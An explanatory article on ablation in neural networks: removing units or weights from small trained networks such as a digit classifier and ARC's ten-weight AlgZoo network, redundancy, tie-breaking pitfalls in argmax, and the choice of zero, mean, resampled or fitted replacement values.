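# Component ablation and redundancy in small neural networks

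## What it means to remove a part of a trained network

Ablation is the removal of one part of a trained neural network to find out what the network cannot do without it. The experimenter overwrites the part with a value that carries no information about the input, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the network again. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, call this the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network, artificial or biological. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining networks, also lists it under the name "knockout".

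In a network with only a handful of parts, an experimenter can remove each part in turn, and sometimes every combination, without having to guess which ones matter. That makes small networks a good place to check what ablation can show, though the results are not simple to interpret. A network may fail after losing a single weight even though another network without that weight does the same task just as well. It may also perform almost as well as before after losing a unit that contributed to its output.

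### Weights, units and layers

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers, the input, into another list, the output scores. The network that Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained to recognise handwritten digits is a convenient example. Its input consists of 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. These go to a first layer of 20 units. A unit is a small calculation: it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which belongs to that one connection, and adds up the products. If the sum is positive the unit passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ the unit's output is therefore

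max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ).

The 20 outputs feed a second layer of 10 units, and those feed 10 output units, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. This network has 15,980 weights and no biases. Many networks also give each unit a bias, which is a constant that the unit adds to its sum. Weights and biases together are called the network's parameters.

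The weights start out random. Training uses examples with known answers to adjust the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the right answer gets a low score. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the right answer gets the highest score. After training on 60,000 images, the digit network reached an accuracy of 94.64% on 10,000 images that were not used in training. Accuracy usually falls when the loss rises, but removing a part can lower the right answer's score while leaving it the highest, which increases the loss without changing the accuracy.

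### One part at a time

The procedure is short enough to write out in full.

1. Run the intact network on a fixed set of inputs and record its performance.
2. Overwrite one part with the chosen replacement value.
3. Run the damaged network on the same inputs and record its performance again.
4. Put the original part back.
5. Go on to the next part, until every part has had its turn.

In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) removed parts of a network that steered a robot as it guided a metal loop along a curving wire. They recorded the network's output for each image and divided the units of its second-to-last layer into ten groups. Then they set all the weights and biases of one group at a time to zero, leaving the other nine groups intact, and ran the images through again. Only a few of these removals changed the robot's movement much, and none eliminated the network's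 ability to make a given movement.

"Everything else left alone" refers to the weights. Later units apply the same rules to changed inputs, so their outputs change too. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the general form of this intervention as replacing the rule that computes a part's value with a constant while keeping every other rule. The constant is often zero, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this choice is arbitrary, since zero is not guaranteed to be a part's neutral state.

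The choice causes no problems in the digit network. Meyes and colleagues set a unit's incoming weights to zero. Because the unit has no bias, its sum is then zero for every image, so it outputs zero, just as if it were absent. With a positive bias, it would still output a nonzero constant.

Write S for the set of removed parts. The effect of the removal is

Δ(S) = performance of the intact network − performance with S removed,

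so a positive number means damage. (Where loss is the measure, the sign has to flip, because a lower loss is better.) *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes this comparison, with and without the part, as a frequent way of measuring how important a part is. Δ always belongs to a particular set of inputs, and a different set can reverse its sign. When Meyes and colleagues removed unit 3 from the first layer of the digit network, accuracy over all digits fell by 25.4 percentage points, while accuracy on fives rose by 5.7.

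### From brain lesions to deleted units

The reasoning behind ablation comes from physiology. In the nineteenth century, Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities the animals lost. Lesion studies still use this reasoning. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, if damage to a region harms a behaviour, the region presumably helps produce that behaviour. Physiologists long disagreed about how much this reveals. In the twentieth century, Karl Lashley argued that memory suffers in proportion to the amount of cortex destroyed, regardless of location, and that intact regions can take over from damaged ones.

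Researchers were deleting units from artificial networks by the 1980s, at first at random. Millière and Buckner credit this early work with discovering "graceful degradation", in which performance declines gradually as the damage grows. Targeted removals, which test a guess about what a given unit does, resemble lesion studies more closely and share a difficulty with them. When a network spreads one piece of information over many units, and one unit takes part in several jobs, the effect of local damage is hard to attribute to any one function.

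Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult. But in an artificial network, the experimenter can silence any unit exactly, knows every weight, and can record how every other unit responds.

### Necessary, sufficient, redundant

Meyes and colleagues removed each of the 20 units in the first layer of their digit network. The results for five of those units show how unevenly a network can depend on its parts.

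| Unit removed | Δ, in points of accuracy | Where the damage fell |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | mainly on 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | on the total; fives improved |
| 20 | 14.6 | on some forms of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | mainly on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little damage anywhere |

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it from this trained network, with everything else unchanged, eliminates the behaviour. Unit 12 is necessary for most recognition of 1, 4, 7 and 9, where accuracy fell by more than 80 points without it, but not for recognition of 0, 2, 3 and 5, where accuracy changed by less than ten points. Calling a unit "important" is therefore incomplete without naming the behaviour.

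A set of parts is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is removed. Measuring the effect of every part separately does not show how the parts work together, so the parts with the largest single effects may not form a sufficient set. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this on ten versions of a model of fly vision with 604 connections. The experimenters intervened on each connection separately, ranked the connections by effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. They had to keep a median of 320 connections before the remaining network matched the full model on at least six of eight clips of moving stripes.

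Redundancy is one reason for the gap. Parts are redundant when two or more of them can each do a job, so removing only one does little damage. Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy by removing units in pairs, and found pairs whose joint removal did more damage than the two single removals combined. After they removed one such pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, although it had classified those same sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone.

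So if removing a single part gives a small Δ, the part may be idle, or something else may be compensating for its removal. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model built with logic-like units. Removing one unit that tracked a grammatical feature changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, the usual unit of loss for such models. Other units also carried the feature, and erasing it from the output of the model's first layer, and so from all of them, did 148 times as much damage as erasing a random direction of the same size.

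In the digit network, first-layer units 6, 11, 13 and 18 seem more likely to be idle than to have a backup. Removing any one of them did little harm, and their incoming weights still had roughly their starting distribution, as if training had barely changed them. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more networks from different random starts and found the same tendency across their 400 first-layer units, where removing a unit usually did more harm the further its weights had moved from their starting distribution. This correlation cannot rule out a backup for any particular unit.

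Four idle units would suggest that the network has slack, which is how much larger a trained network is than the smallest network of its kind that does the task as well. But Δ does not measure slack, because a removal tests only one network with its current weights. Measuring slack requires comparing that network with others, including some that nobody has trained.

### Three questions about one missing part

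Suppose a bakery employs three people, and only one of them, Marta, can work the oven. If she stays home tomorrow and nobody changes anything, there will be no bread. If the other two then get a month to learn the oven, the bakery will make bread again. Marta's day at home doesn't show whether the bakery ever needed three people to bake that much bread.

Researchers can ask whether a network, as trained, depends on a part, whether the rest of the network could adjust to losing it, and whether the task requires it at all. Ablation tests only the first. Testing the second requires training the damaged network further, and testing the third requires finding a smaller network that works or proving that none exists.

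A network can also need the job a component does even if removing that component doesn't hurt performance, because another component may be able to do the same job. If Marta's colleague Jon can also work the oven, either of them can stay home and the shelves will still be full, but the bakery still needs someone at the oven.

Meyes and colleagues found a clear case of a network that depended on certain parts but could adjust to losing most of them with a little more training. The network was VGG-19, a far larger one for recognising photographs, with 19 layers of weights. They deleted a quarter of the filters (groups of units that detect one pattern across the whole image) in each of the two layers where deletions did most harm. They measured accuracy by how often the right label was among the five with the highest scores. It dropped after the deletions, much further in some runs than in others,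 but one further pass through the training data brought it to within a point of the original. They went on deleting and retraining until about 80% of the filters in a layer were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within four points.

If the retrained network performs as well as the original, this also shows that a smaller network can do the task equally well. Failure to recover doesn't rule out such a network, because longer training, a different random start or a design worked out by hand might still succeed.

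### The other meaning of "ablation"

In most machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" is a different experiment, in which researchers leave out or alter one feature of a design, train the model again from scratch and compare the result with the full design. Allen Newell brought the word into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, where the components were ones engineers had built on purpose. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 of these design experiments from 83 papers; 41% removed a component and 59% modified one. These studies can be very large; *ABLATOR* (Fostiropoulos and Itti, 2023) evaluated 2,337 models to compare variations in architecture, training settings and data preparation.

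Lillian and colleagues objected in 2018 that this practice resembles a search over settings more than biological ablation. The two uses of the term are now thoroughly mixed. For example, Abramovich and Chechik explain ablation experiments of the design kind by citing the 2019 work of Meyes and colleagues, who deleted units from trained networks.

A model that never had the feature can adapt throughout training and learn another solution. If it does well, the task can be done without the feature, at least with that design and training method. This result does not show whether an existing network that has the feature relies on it.

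### How small is small

A network is small enough for exhaustive testing if it has few enough parts to remove each one. *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network for that task has ten weights, so there are ten ways to remove a single weight and 1,023 ways to remove one or more, all of which any laptop can test.

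The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A network with 432 weights, also from ARC, has 432 possible single removals and 93,096 pairs, but about 10¹³⁰ combinations in all. Testing each part alone is therefore practical for networks with up to several thousand weights, while testing every combination is feasible only for a few dozen parts. The number of parts also depends on what counts as one. The digit network has almost 16,000 weights but only 30 hidden units.

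Even small networks can be hard to understand. The largest of these networks that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. A substantial effort has so far failed to explain the one with 432 parameters, although removing each of its weights in turn takes very little computation.

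## A ten-weight network with every part removed

The smallest *AlgZoo* network for finding the second-largest number has ten weights, few enough to work out the effect of every removal by hand. ARC released *AlgZoo* because it thinks researchers who hope to understand networks completely have worked too much on partial accounts of enormous networks and too little on slightly complex ones. The collection has four families of networks, one for each task. Some are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Others are recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry their units' outputs from each step to the next.

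For ARC, explaining a network means calculating how well it performs from its weights, by reasoning about its structure instead of running it on many examples. ARC has explained the ten-weight network by that standard. Its analyses also led to better networks. The trained 32-weight network finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5% of the time, while a version with weights ARC chose by hand succeeds 99.99% of the time. The trained ten-weight network, which has only two numbers to compare, makes about one mistake in 13,000, and the hand-built version makes none.

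The hand-built version is the easier one to take apart, because each of its weights is either +1 or −1.

### How the network finds the smaller number

The network must identify the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. It reads x₀ and then x₁, and must answer "first" if x₀ is smaller and "second" if x₁ is. It has two hidden units, A and B, and three kinds of weight.

- Two input weights carry each number to the units as it arrives, +1 to A and −1 to B.
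- Four recurrent weights carry the units' outputs from one step to the next. Each unit receives its own previous output times −1 and the other unit's previous output times +1.
- Four output weights turn the units' final outputs into two scores. A counts +1 towards the score for "first" and −1 towards the score for "second", and B counts the other way round.

In ARC's matrix notation, with one row for each unit or score that receives the signal, the ten weights are W_hi = (+1, −1), W_hh = ((−1, +1), (+1, −1)) and W_oh = ((+1, −1), (−1, +1)).

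Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the rule that each unit applies to its sum. Both units start at zero, so after the first number their outputs are

a₁ = ReLU(x₀) and b₁ = ReLU(−x₀).

If x₀ is positive, A holds it and B is at zero. If x₀ is negative, B holds its size and A is at zero. In both cases a₁ − b₁ = x₀, so the two units together have kept the first number, though neither could have kept it alone. After the second number the outputs are

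a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − a₁ + b₁) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

b₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + a₁ − b₁) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

Now A is active when the second number is larger, and B is active when the first is. The scores are

s₀ = a₂ − b₂ = x₁ − x₀ and s₁ = b₂ − a₂ = x₀ − x₁,

and the higher score always belongs to the smaller number. With the inputs 3 and 2, for example, A goes to 3 and then to ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, while B goes to 0 and then to ReLU(−2 + 3) = 1. The scores are −1 for "first" and 1 for "second", so the network picks out the 2.

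### Accuracy as a share of a circle

ARC measures accuracy on independent standard Gaussian inputs, so each number comes from the same bell curve around zero. With x₀ on the horizontal axis and x₁ on the vertical axis, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The network has no biases, so doubling both inputs doubles both scores and leaves the answer unchanged. The answer therefore depends only on the direction of the point (x₀, x₁), and accuracy is the share of the full circle in which the answer is right. This remains true when weights are set to zero, so the accuracy of each damaged network can also be calculated from angles, without sampling test inputs.

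ARC uses the same geometry to explain the trained network's mistakes. Close to the line x₀ = x₁, the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on its weights. They should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the line where the network switches its answer is tilted from x₀ = x₁ by about half of 1/2¹¹ radians. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between these lines, which together span about 1/2¹¹ of the 2π radians in a circle. This gives one error in about 2π × 2¹¹, or 13,000, inputs, very close to the rate ARC measured. Reaching the same precision by testing would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

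This calculation works because the trained network has only six regions to check, and within each region its scores change in proportion to the inputs. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC does not regard checking them one by one as a real explanation of longer networks.

### Ten single removals

The figures below are calculated from the hand-built weights and were not published by ARC. Each row shows the result of setting one weight to zero and leaving the other nine unchanged. An input weight acts at both steps, so removing it affects both. Some removals leave the two scores exactly equal on some inputs. The last two columns give the accuracy when these ties are settled by a coin toss and when they are always settled in favour of "first".

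| Weight removed | Value | Inputs left tied | Accuracy, coin | Accuracy, ties to "first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | +1 | 1/4 | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Input to B | −1 | 1/4 | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| A to A | −1 | none | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| B to B | −1 | none | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| B to A | +1 | 1/8 | 93.75% | 100% |
| A to B | +1 | 1/8 | 93.75% | 87.5% |
| A to "first" | +1 | none | 100% | 100% |
| A to "second" | −1 | none | 100% | 100% |
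| B to "first" | −1 | none | 100% | 100% |
| B to "second" | +1 | none | 100% | 100% |

The intact network scores 100%, so Δ, the effect of a removal, is 100% minus the score in each row. No single removal destroys the behaviour. The two input weights matter most when a coin flip breaks ties, and the four output weights seem not to matter at all.

The weight from A to itself lowers A at the second step by the first number, x₀, when x₀ is positive. Without this weight, the inputs 3 and 2 leave A at 2 instead of 0, while B is still 1, and the network wrongly answers "first". This error occurs whenever x₀ is positive and x₁ lies between half of x₀ and x₀. On the plot, these inputs form the wedge between lines of slope ½ and 1, which spans 18.4 degrees, or 5.1% of the circle. Removing the weight from B to itself causes errors in the mirror image of this wedge, among negative inputs.

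The two recurrent weights with the value +1 increase a unit's value. Removing one of them leaves both units at zero on some inputs but produces no wrong comparisons. Without the weight from B to A, A receives no signal from a negative first number. With the inputs −3 and −2, A should end at ReLU(−2 + 3) = 1, but it ends at ReLU(−2) = 0. B is also at zero because the first number is smaller, so both scores are zero. This happens wherever x₀ < x₁ < 0, which is one eighth of the circle.

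Removing an input weight does both kinds of damage. Without its input weight, A receives only what B passes on, and B passes something on only when x₀ is negative. When both numbers are positive, both units end at zero, which accounts for the ties on a quarter of the inputs. The right answer is "first" for half of those inputs and "second" for the other half, so breaking the ties with either a coin flip or a fixed rule loses 12.5 points of accuracy. When both numbers are negative, A ends too high, and the network gets another 5.1% wedge of the inputs wrong.

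Removing any one of the four output weights doesn't change the network's answers because, in the intact network, the two scores are exact negatives of each other. If A's weight to "first" is removed, then when A is active, the score for "first" is 0 instead of a₂, but the score for "second" is still −a₂, which is lower. The order of the scores stays the same on every input, but the gap between them shrinks by half whenever A is active.

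That smaller gap doesn't change the accuracy, but it raises the loss. ARC trained its networks on a loss that, with two possible answers, equals ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a single input, where m is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, this loss is 0.207 nats for the intact hand-built network and 0.273 nats after any one output weight is removed. The network still gives every answer correctly without that weight, but with a smaller margin, so whether it "depends on" the weight is determined partly by the measure used.

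### Removing a whole unit

Removing a unit takes away more than removing any one of its weights. The unit also has to stay removed for the whole run, since a unit that is zero after the first step could otherwise become active again at the second. The published software library candle-mi, which has tools for *AlgZoo* networks, keeps the unit removed by setting its output to zero after every step.

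With A at zero throughout, B ends at

b₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − ReLU(−x₀)).

This is positive when x₁ is negative and x₀ is positive, and also when both are negative and x₁ is the smaller. These two regions cover three eighths of the circle, and the network correctly outputs "second" in both. On the other five eighths, B is zero, so both scores are zero and don't determine an answer.

A coin flip gets half of those ties right, which brings the accuracy to 3/8 + 5/16 = 11/16, or 68.75%. Removing B instead gives the same accuracy because the two units are exact mirror images. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the roles of A and B and swaps the two scores, and Gaussian inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative.

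That symmetry disappears once ties always go to "first". Without A, "first" is right in four of the five tied eighths, because no input with x₀ < x₁ makes B active, and accuracy rises to 87.5%. Without B, A can only produce the answer "first" and ties also go to "first", so the network gives that answer to every input and is right half the time.

| Removed at every step | Inputs left tied | Coin | Ties to "first" | Ties to "second" |
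|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 5/8 | 68.75% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Unit B | 5/8 | 68.75% | 50% | 87.5% |

So removing A has an effect of 12.5 points and removing B has an effect of 50, although they do the same job for opposite halves of the inputs. The difference comes entirely from outside the network, in the line of code that chooses an answer when two scores are equal.

A network with no recurrent weights serves as a small test case for the candle-mi code. It retains no information about the first number and answers "first" if x₁ is positive and "second" if it is negative. This rule is correct for 75% of Gaussian inputs. If ties are broken by a coin flip, removing one unit therefore lowers accuracy more than removing the network's entire memory of the first number, because the surviving unit can only produce one of the two answers.

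### What software does with a tie

Argmax, the function that turns scores into an answer, usually picks the first of several equal scores. The documentation for PyTorch, one of the most widely used neural network libraries, gives this as the rule for *torch.argmax*. The argmax in candle-mi also picks the first, because it goes through the scores in order and changes its choice only when a later score is strictly higher. Candle-mi's ablation tool removes every unit and every pair of units in turn and uses this function to score each damaged network. Because the code does not handle ties separately and sorts the removals by damage, it would rank B well ahead of A for the hand-built network.

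The direction of this bias can even depend on the software version. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6.0 reported that argmax returned the last position for a list of four zeros. A respondent recalled that the developers had fixed this from version 1.7 onwards. If ties go to the last position, the figures for A and B swap, so updating the library could change which unit appears important even though no weight had changed.

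Researchers found the same problem several years ago in much larger networks that nobody had ablated. These networks complete knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts of the form "this is related to that". Such a network scores every candidate for a missing entry and is graded on how high the right candidate ranks. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) examined several networks whose published results were surprisingly good on one set of facts and poor on another. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates had exactly the same score as the right one. The ties occurred because ReLU set so many units to zero that the network could not distinguish very different candidates. In two of the networks, 87% and 92% of the units were at zero for the right candidates, compared with about 41% in a network without the problem.

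The testing code for those networks had placed the right candidate ahead of all those tied with it. Under that rule, a network that gives every candidate the same score gets perfect marks. Sun and colleagues measured one network, CapsE, by the average of one divided by the right candidate's rank, so that 1 is perfect. CapsE scored 0.511 under the original rule, 0.150 when they placed the right candidate at random among those tied with it, and 0.134 when they placed it last among them. Networks with few ties scored the same under all three rules.

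Ablation makes such ties more likely because it adds zeros to a network that may already have many. In the ten-weight network, removing a single unit leaves more than half of all inputs tied.

There is some disagreement about how to handle ties. Sun and colleagues recommend random placement, and *GLIDR* (2025), a later system for learning rules from knowledge graphs, follows that advice. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), a comparison of many such systems, prefers an "average" policy and notes that most publications did not report their rule. For a network with two possible answers, the choice hardly matters. Both policies treat A and B alike, and averaging gives half a point for each tie, which is what random placement gives in the long run, but without the random variation.

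However, neither remedy distinguishes a network that produces a tie from one that gives a wrong answer. With A removed, the hand-built network makes no wrong comparisons and loses accuracy only through ties, whereas removing A's weight to itself lowers accuracy only through wrong answers. Accuracy shows this difference only if the share of tied inputs is reported with it. The loss needs no tie-breaking rule, since two equal scores always give a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whichever answer is right.

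### Output weights two at a time

Removing any one of the four output weights alone does not change accuracy, but removing them in pairs shows that they are not all unnecessary. There are six possible pairs.

| Pair of output weights removed | Inputs left tied | Accuracy, coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights to "first" | none | 100% |
| Both weights to "second" | none | 100% |
| Both weights with the value −1 | none | 100% |
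| Both weights with the value +1 | none | 100% |
| Both weights from A | 1/2 | 75% |
| Both weights from B | 1/2 | 75% |

In the third row, removing the two −1s leaves a₂ as the score for "first" and b₂ as the score for "second". Unless the inputs are equal, only the right answer's score is positive. In the first row, the score for "first" is always zero, and the score for "second" is x₀ − x₁, which is positive when the right answer is "second" and negative when it is "first". The other two free pairs work in similar ways.

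The two damaging pair removals each cut a unit off from both scores. Without its output weights, A can still influence B between the two steps, so B works perfectly and the network outputs "second" whenever it should. But when the right answer is "first", as it is for half of all inputs, B is at zero and nothing else reaches the scores. Accuracy is 75%, compared with 68.75% when A is removed altogether. The 6.25-point difference arises because A still passes the first number to B at the first step when that number is positive.

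Removing two weights together can therefore lower the score by 25 points even when removing either one alone has no effect. By the general formula for interactions, A's two output weights are redundant with each other, and so are B's. A weight from A and a weight from B are not, since removing one of each has no effect. Any three of the output weights include both weights from one of the units, so removing three always leaves half the inputs tied. The network keeps its full score only if each unit retains at least one output weight, and either one is enough. The effects of removing single weights can't reveal this rule, because all four are zero.

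Here, too, the choice of tie rule can hide a part's contribution. If ties go to "first", cutting A off from both scores doesn't reduce accuracy, because the software gives the answer that A would have given. The same cut to B leaves accuracy at 50%. Under this rule, the hand-built network can also lose three of its four output weights and keep perfect accuracy, as long as the remaining weight is one of B's two. The network then produces only one of the two answers, and the scoring code supplies the other by breaking ties.

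### How much carries over to the trained network

The trained network's weights have the same signs as those of the hand-built one but different magnitudes. To compare the two, ARC rescaled the trained network's units so that the input weights became exactly +1 and −1. Multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number does not change the network's answers or the effect of setting a weight or unit to zero. After rescaling, the weight from each unit to itself lies between −1 and 0, and the weight from each unit to the other is at least +1.

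These ranges are enough to show that the problem with ties also occurs in the trained network. Without A, B and both scores are exactly zero on between half and five eighths of the inputs, depending on the size of B's weight to itself. When ties go to "first", accuracy without A is between 75% and 87.5%. Without B, it is exactly 50%, as in the hand-built version, because the network again outputs "first" every time. Removing B therefore lowers accuracy by at least 25 points more than removing A.

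Removing an output weight that the hand-built network can do without causes errors in the trained network, even though both solve the same task with ten weights in the same arrangement. In the hand-built network, A and B are never active together at the end. In the trained network they are, in a wedge around each end of the line x₀ = x₁, and there the right answer depends on a close balance between their contributions to the scores, which training brought to within one part in 2¹¹. Removing one output weight upsets this balance, so the line at which the network switches its answer swings away from x₀ = x₁, and some inputs that used to be classified correctly are now misclassified. These errors stay inside the two wedges, so their number depends on how wide the wedges are.

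## Which part is removed, and what is put in its place

Zero was a convenient replacement in the ten-weight network because each unit already outputs zero on about half of all inputs, so the rest of the network regularly receives zeros. In many other networks, some units never output anything close to zero. Such a unit can appear to be the most important part of the network or to do nothing, depending on the value an experimenter substitutes for its output.

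### A unit that always outputs about 5

A made-up network answers "yes" if z + u − 5 is positive and "no" otherwise. Here z is a useful signal, equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2, and u is the output of one unit. The unit outputs 4.9 on half of the inputs and 5.1 on the other half, regardless of z, so it does little except cancel the −5.

If an experimenter sets the unit to zero, the sum becomes z − 5, which is never higher than −3, so the network outputs "no" every time and half of its outputs change. If the experimenter instead replaces the unit's value with its mean, 5, the sum becomes z, and 97.5% of the outputs stay the same. The others change only where z is within 0.1 of zero.

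Both measurements are correct. This network's performance depends on the unit's output being close to 5, but hardly on whether it is 4.9 or 5.1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason, writes a part's output on an input x as μ + δ(x), where μ is the part's mean output over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the deviation from that mean on x. Zero replacement removes both terms, while mean replacement removes only δ(x).

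Replacing a unit with a constant is also equivalent to deleting the unit and changing the biases of the next layer. A unit fixed at the value a, with an outgoing weight w, adds a × w to the next unit's sum on every input, as a bias would. In the made-up network, deleting the unit and changing the bias from −5 to 0 would give the same answers as mean replacement. The original network depends on the unit, but after this small adjustment, a smaller network without it gives nearly all the same answers.

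### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be the value of a part A on the input x, and M(x) the output of the intact network. Write M_A(x, a) for the output when the experimenter overwrites A with the value a. The usual choices for a are:

- zero: a = 0
- the mean: a = E[A(X′)], the part's average value over a set of inputs X′
- a resampled value: a = A(X′), the part's value on another input, drawn at random
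- a fitted constant: a = a*, the constant that keeps the outputs as close as possible to the original ones.

a* is the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))], where L measures how far apart two outputs are. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson introduced this choice in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They usually start from the mean and adjust it in small steps, as in training, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

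None of these four values depends on x, and Li and Janson call any such method "total" ablation. In a popular partial alternative, researchers prepare a twin of each sentence that differs in the relevant detail, such as the names in it, and replace the part's value with its value on the twin. This "counterfactual" value fits well with the rest of the sentence, but for that reason it can carry information about x. A carelessly computed mean can do the same. Li and Janson take a separate mean for each position in a sentence. If only one sentence in the set reaches the last position, the mean there is that sentence's own value, so they pool the late positions.

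In other cases, replacing a unit's output with its mean does more damage than replacing it with zero. Suppose a different unit's output, u, is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, to signal that the answer must be "no". A later unit computes ReLU(u − 0.5), and the network subtracts four times the result from z. The mean of u is 1, a value it never takes. Fixing u at 1 makes the network subtract 2 from z on every input and always answer "no". Fixing u at 0 does much less damage, because u is already 0 on most inputs. The table gives the share of answers that stay the same in each of the two made-up networks.

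| Replacement | Unit that outputs about 5 | Unit that outputs 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 95% |
| Mean | 97.5% | 55% |
| Value on another input | 97.5% | 91% |
| Fitted constant | 97.5% | 95% |

### Missing information and false information

Training adjusts the later layers of a network only to the values that earlier parts produce. In the first made-up network, the unit never outputs zero, so training did not adjust the later layers to handle a zero.

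Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. In deletion, the network loses information about the input x that the part used to carry. In what they call spoofing, the replacement introduces false information. This can make the network treat x as a different input, or it can conflict with what the remaining parts convey and produce values in later layers that never came up in training.

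They illustrate the difference with a network that has only two possible inputs and relies on a single part to tell them apart. If the network merely lost that information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693 nats. If the experimenter instead replaces the part's value with its value for the other input, which also occurred during training, the network gives the wrong answer with complete certainty and the loss is infinite.

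Researchers often call the problem with setting a part's value to zero "out-of-distribution", a term Li and Janson consider too broad for parts inside a network. The other units in a layer usually determine a unit's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that never occurred in training. Some of these combinations are harmless because later layers respond to the new value just as they did to the old one.

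They argue that the fitted constant does the least damage of all total methods. A resampled value is a random choice among constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those constants would give, which can't be lower than the lowest loss any constant achieves. The same holds for every replacement that is independent of the input. All total methods remove the same amount of information, so any damage beyond the fitted constant's must come from spoofing.

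That extra damage was large in GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. Li and Janson used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They removed each of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and each of its 12 blocks of ordinary units. For the median part, substituting the fitted constant did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, 17.7% as much as substituting a resampled value and 33.0% as much as substituting the mean.

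The parts' order of importance also changed. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual replacement, which they regard as the best of the older methods where suitable twins exist. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.907 for the fitted constant, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

Even a fitted constant cannot always prevent spoofing. If a part always carries strong and exact information about the input, every value it could take may indicate a particular input. Li and Janson also admit that fitting may activate a mechanism that the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely when the task is complex, because a network with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. This is only a presumption, and the redundant pairs in the digit network show that trained networks do keep some duplicates.

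Training can also make zero a safe replacement value. Dropout, a training method, sets randomly chosen units to zero at every step, so later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Zeroing a part then measures the effect of deleting it more accurately, but dropout also makes the network more redundant by training it to spread each function over many parts.

### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

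In the preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found neurons much like the unit that always outputs about 5 in Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with roughly 0.6 billion parameters. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B. Yavuz measured the margin between the scores of the right and the wrong letter, and selected 12 neurons from two layers by how setting them to zero affected that margin.

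Zeroing all 12 neurons at the last position of the question lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons left it unchanged. The 12 neurons had similar effects when Yavuz reworded the questions, and zeroing them on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that these neurons store the model's knowledge of capitals.

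Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1% or less, even when the right letter for the other question was different. Replacing the values with their mean over the other questions had no effect either. The neurons' values had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information specific to the question.

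The selection procedure may have favoured neurons like these. Yavuz estimated the effect of zeroing a neuron by multiplying its value by the sensitivity of the margin to that value, so a neuron with a large constant output can rank high whether or not it responds to the question. The result is also limited to one small model and 20 questions in the same format. Values from other capital questions cannot show whether the neurons distinguish such questions from other text, because that information would be the same for every capital question.

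In a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz got a different result with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Zeroing 12 neurons selected for each question lowered the margin by a median of 131%, enough to reverse the model's preference, and replacing their values with those from a different question lowered it by 137%. These neurons carried something that differed from one question to the next.

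### When the choice makes little difference

If a part's mean is close to zero, replacing it with zero is nearly the same as replacing it with its mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven language models by removing the 1% of units most involved in various points of grammar. In five of the models, where mean values were around a ten-thousandth or less, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many units have means well away from zero. Li and Janson's figures also come from a GPT-2 model, so the gap they found between zero and mean replacement may be wider than in most newer models.

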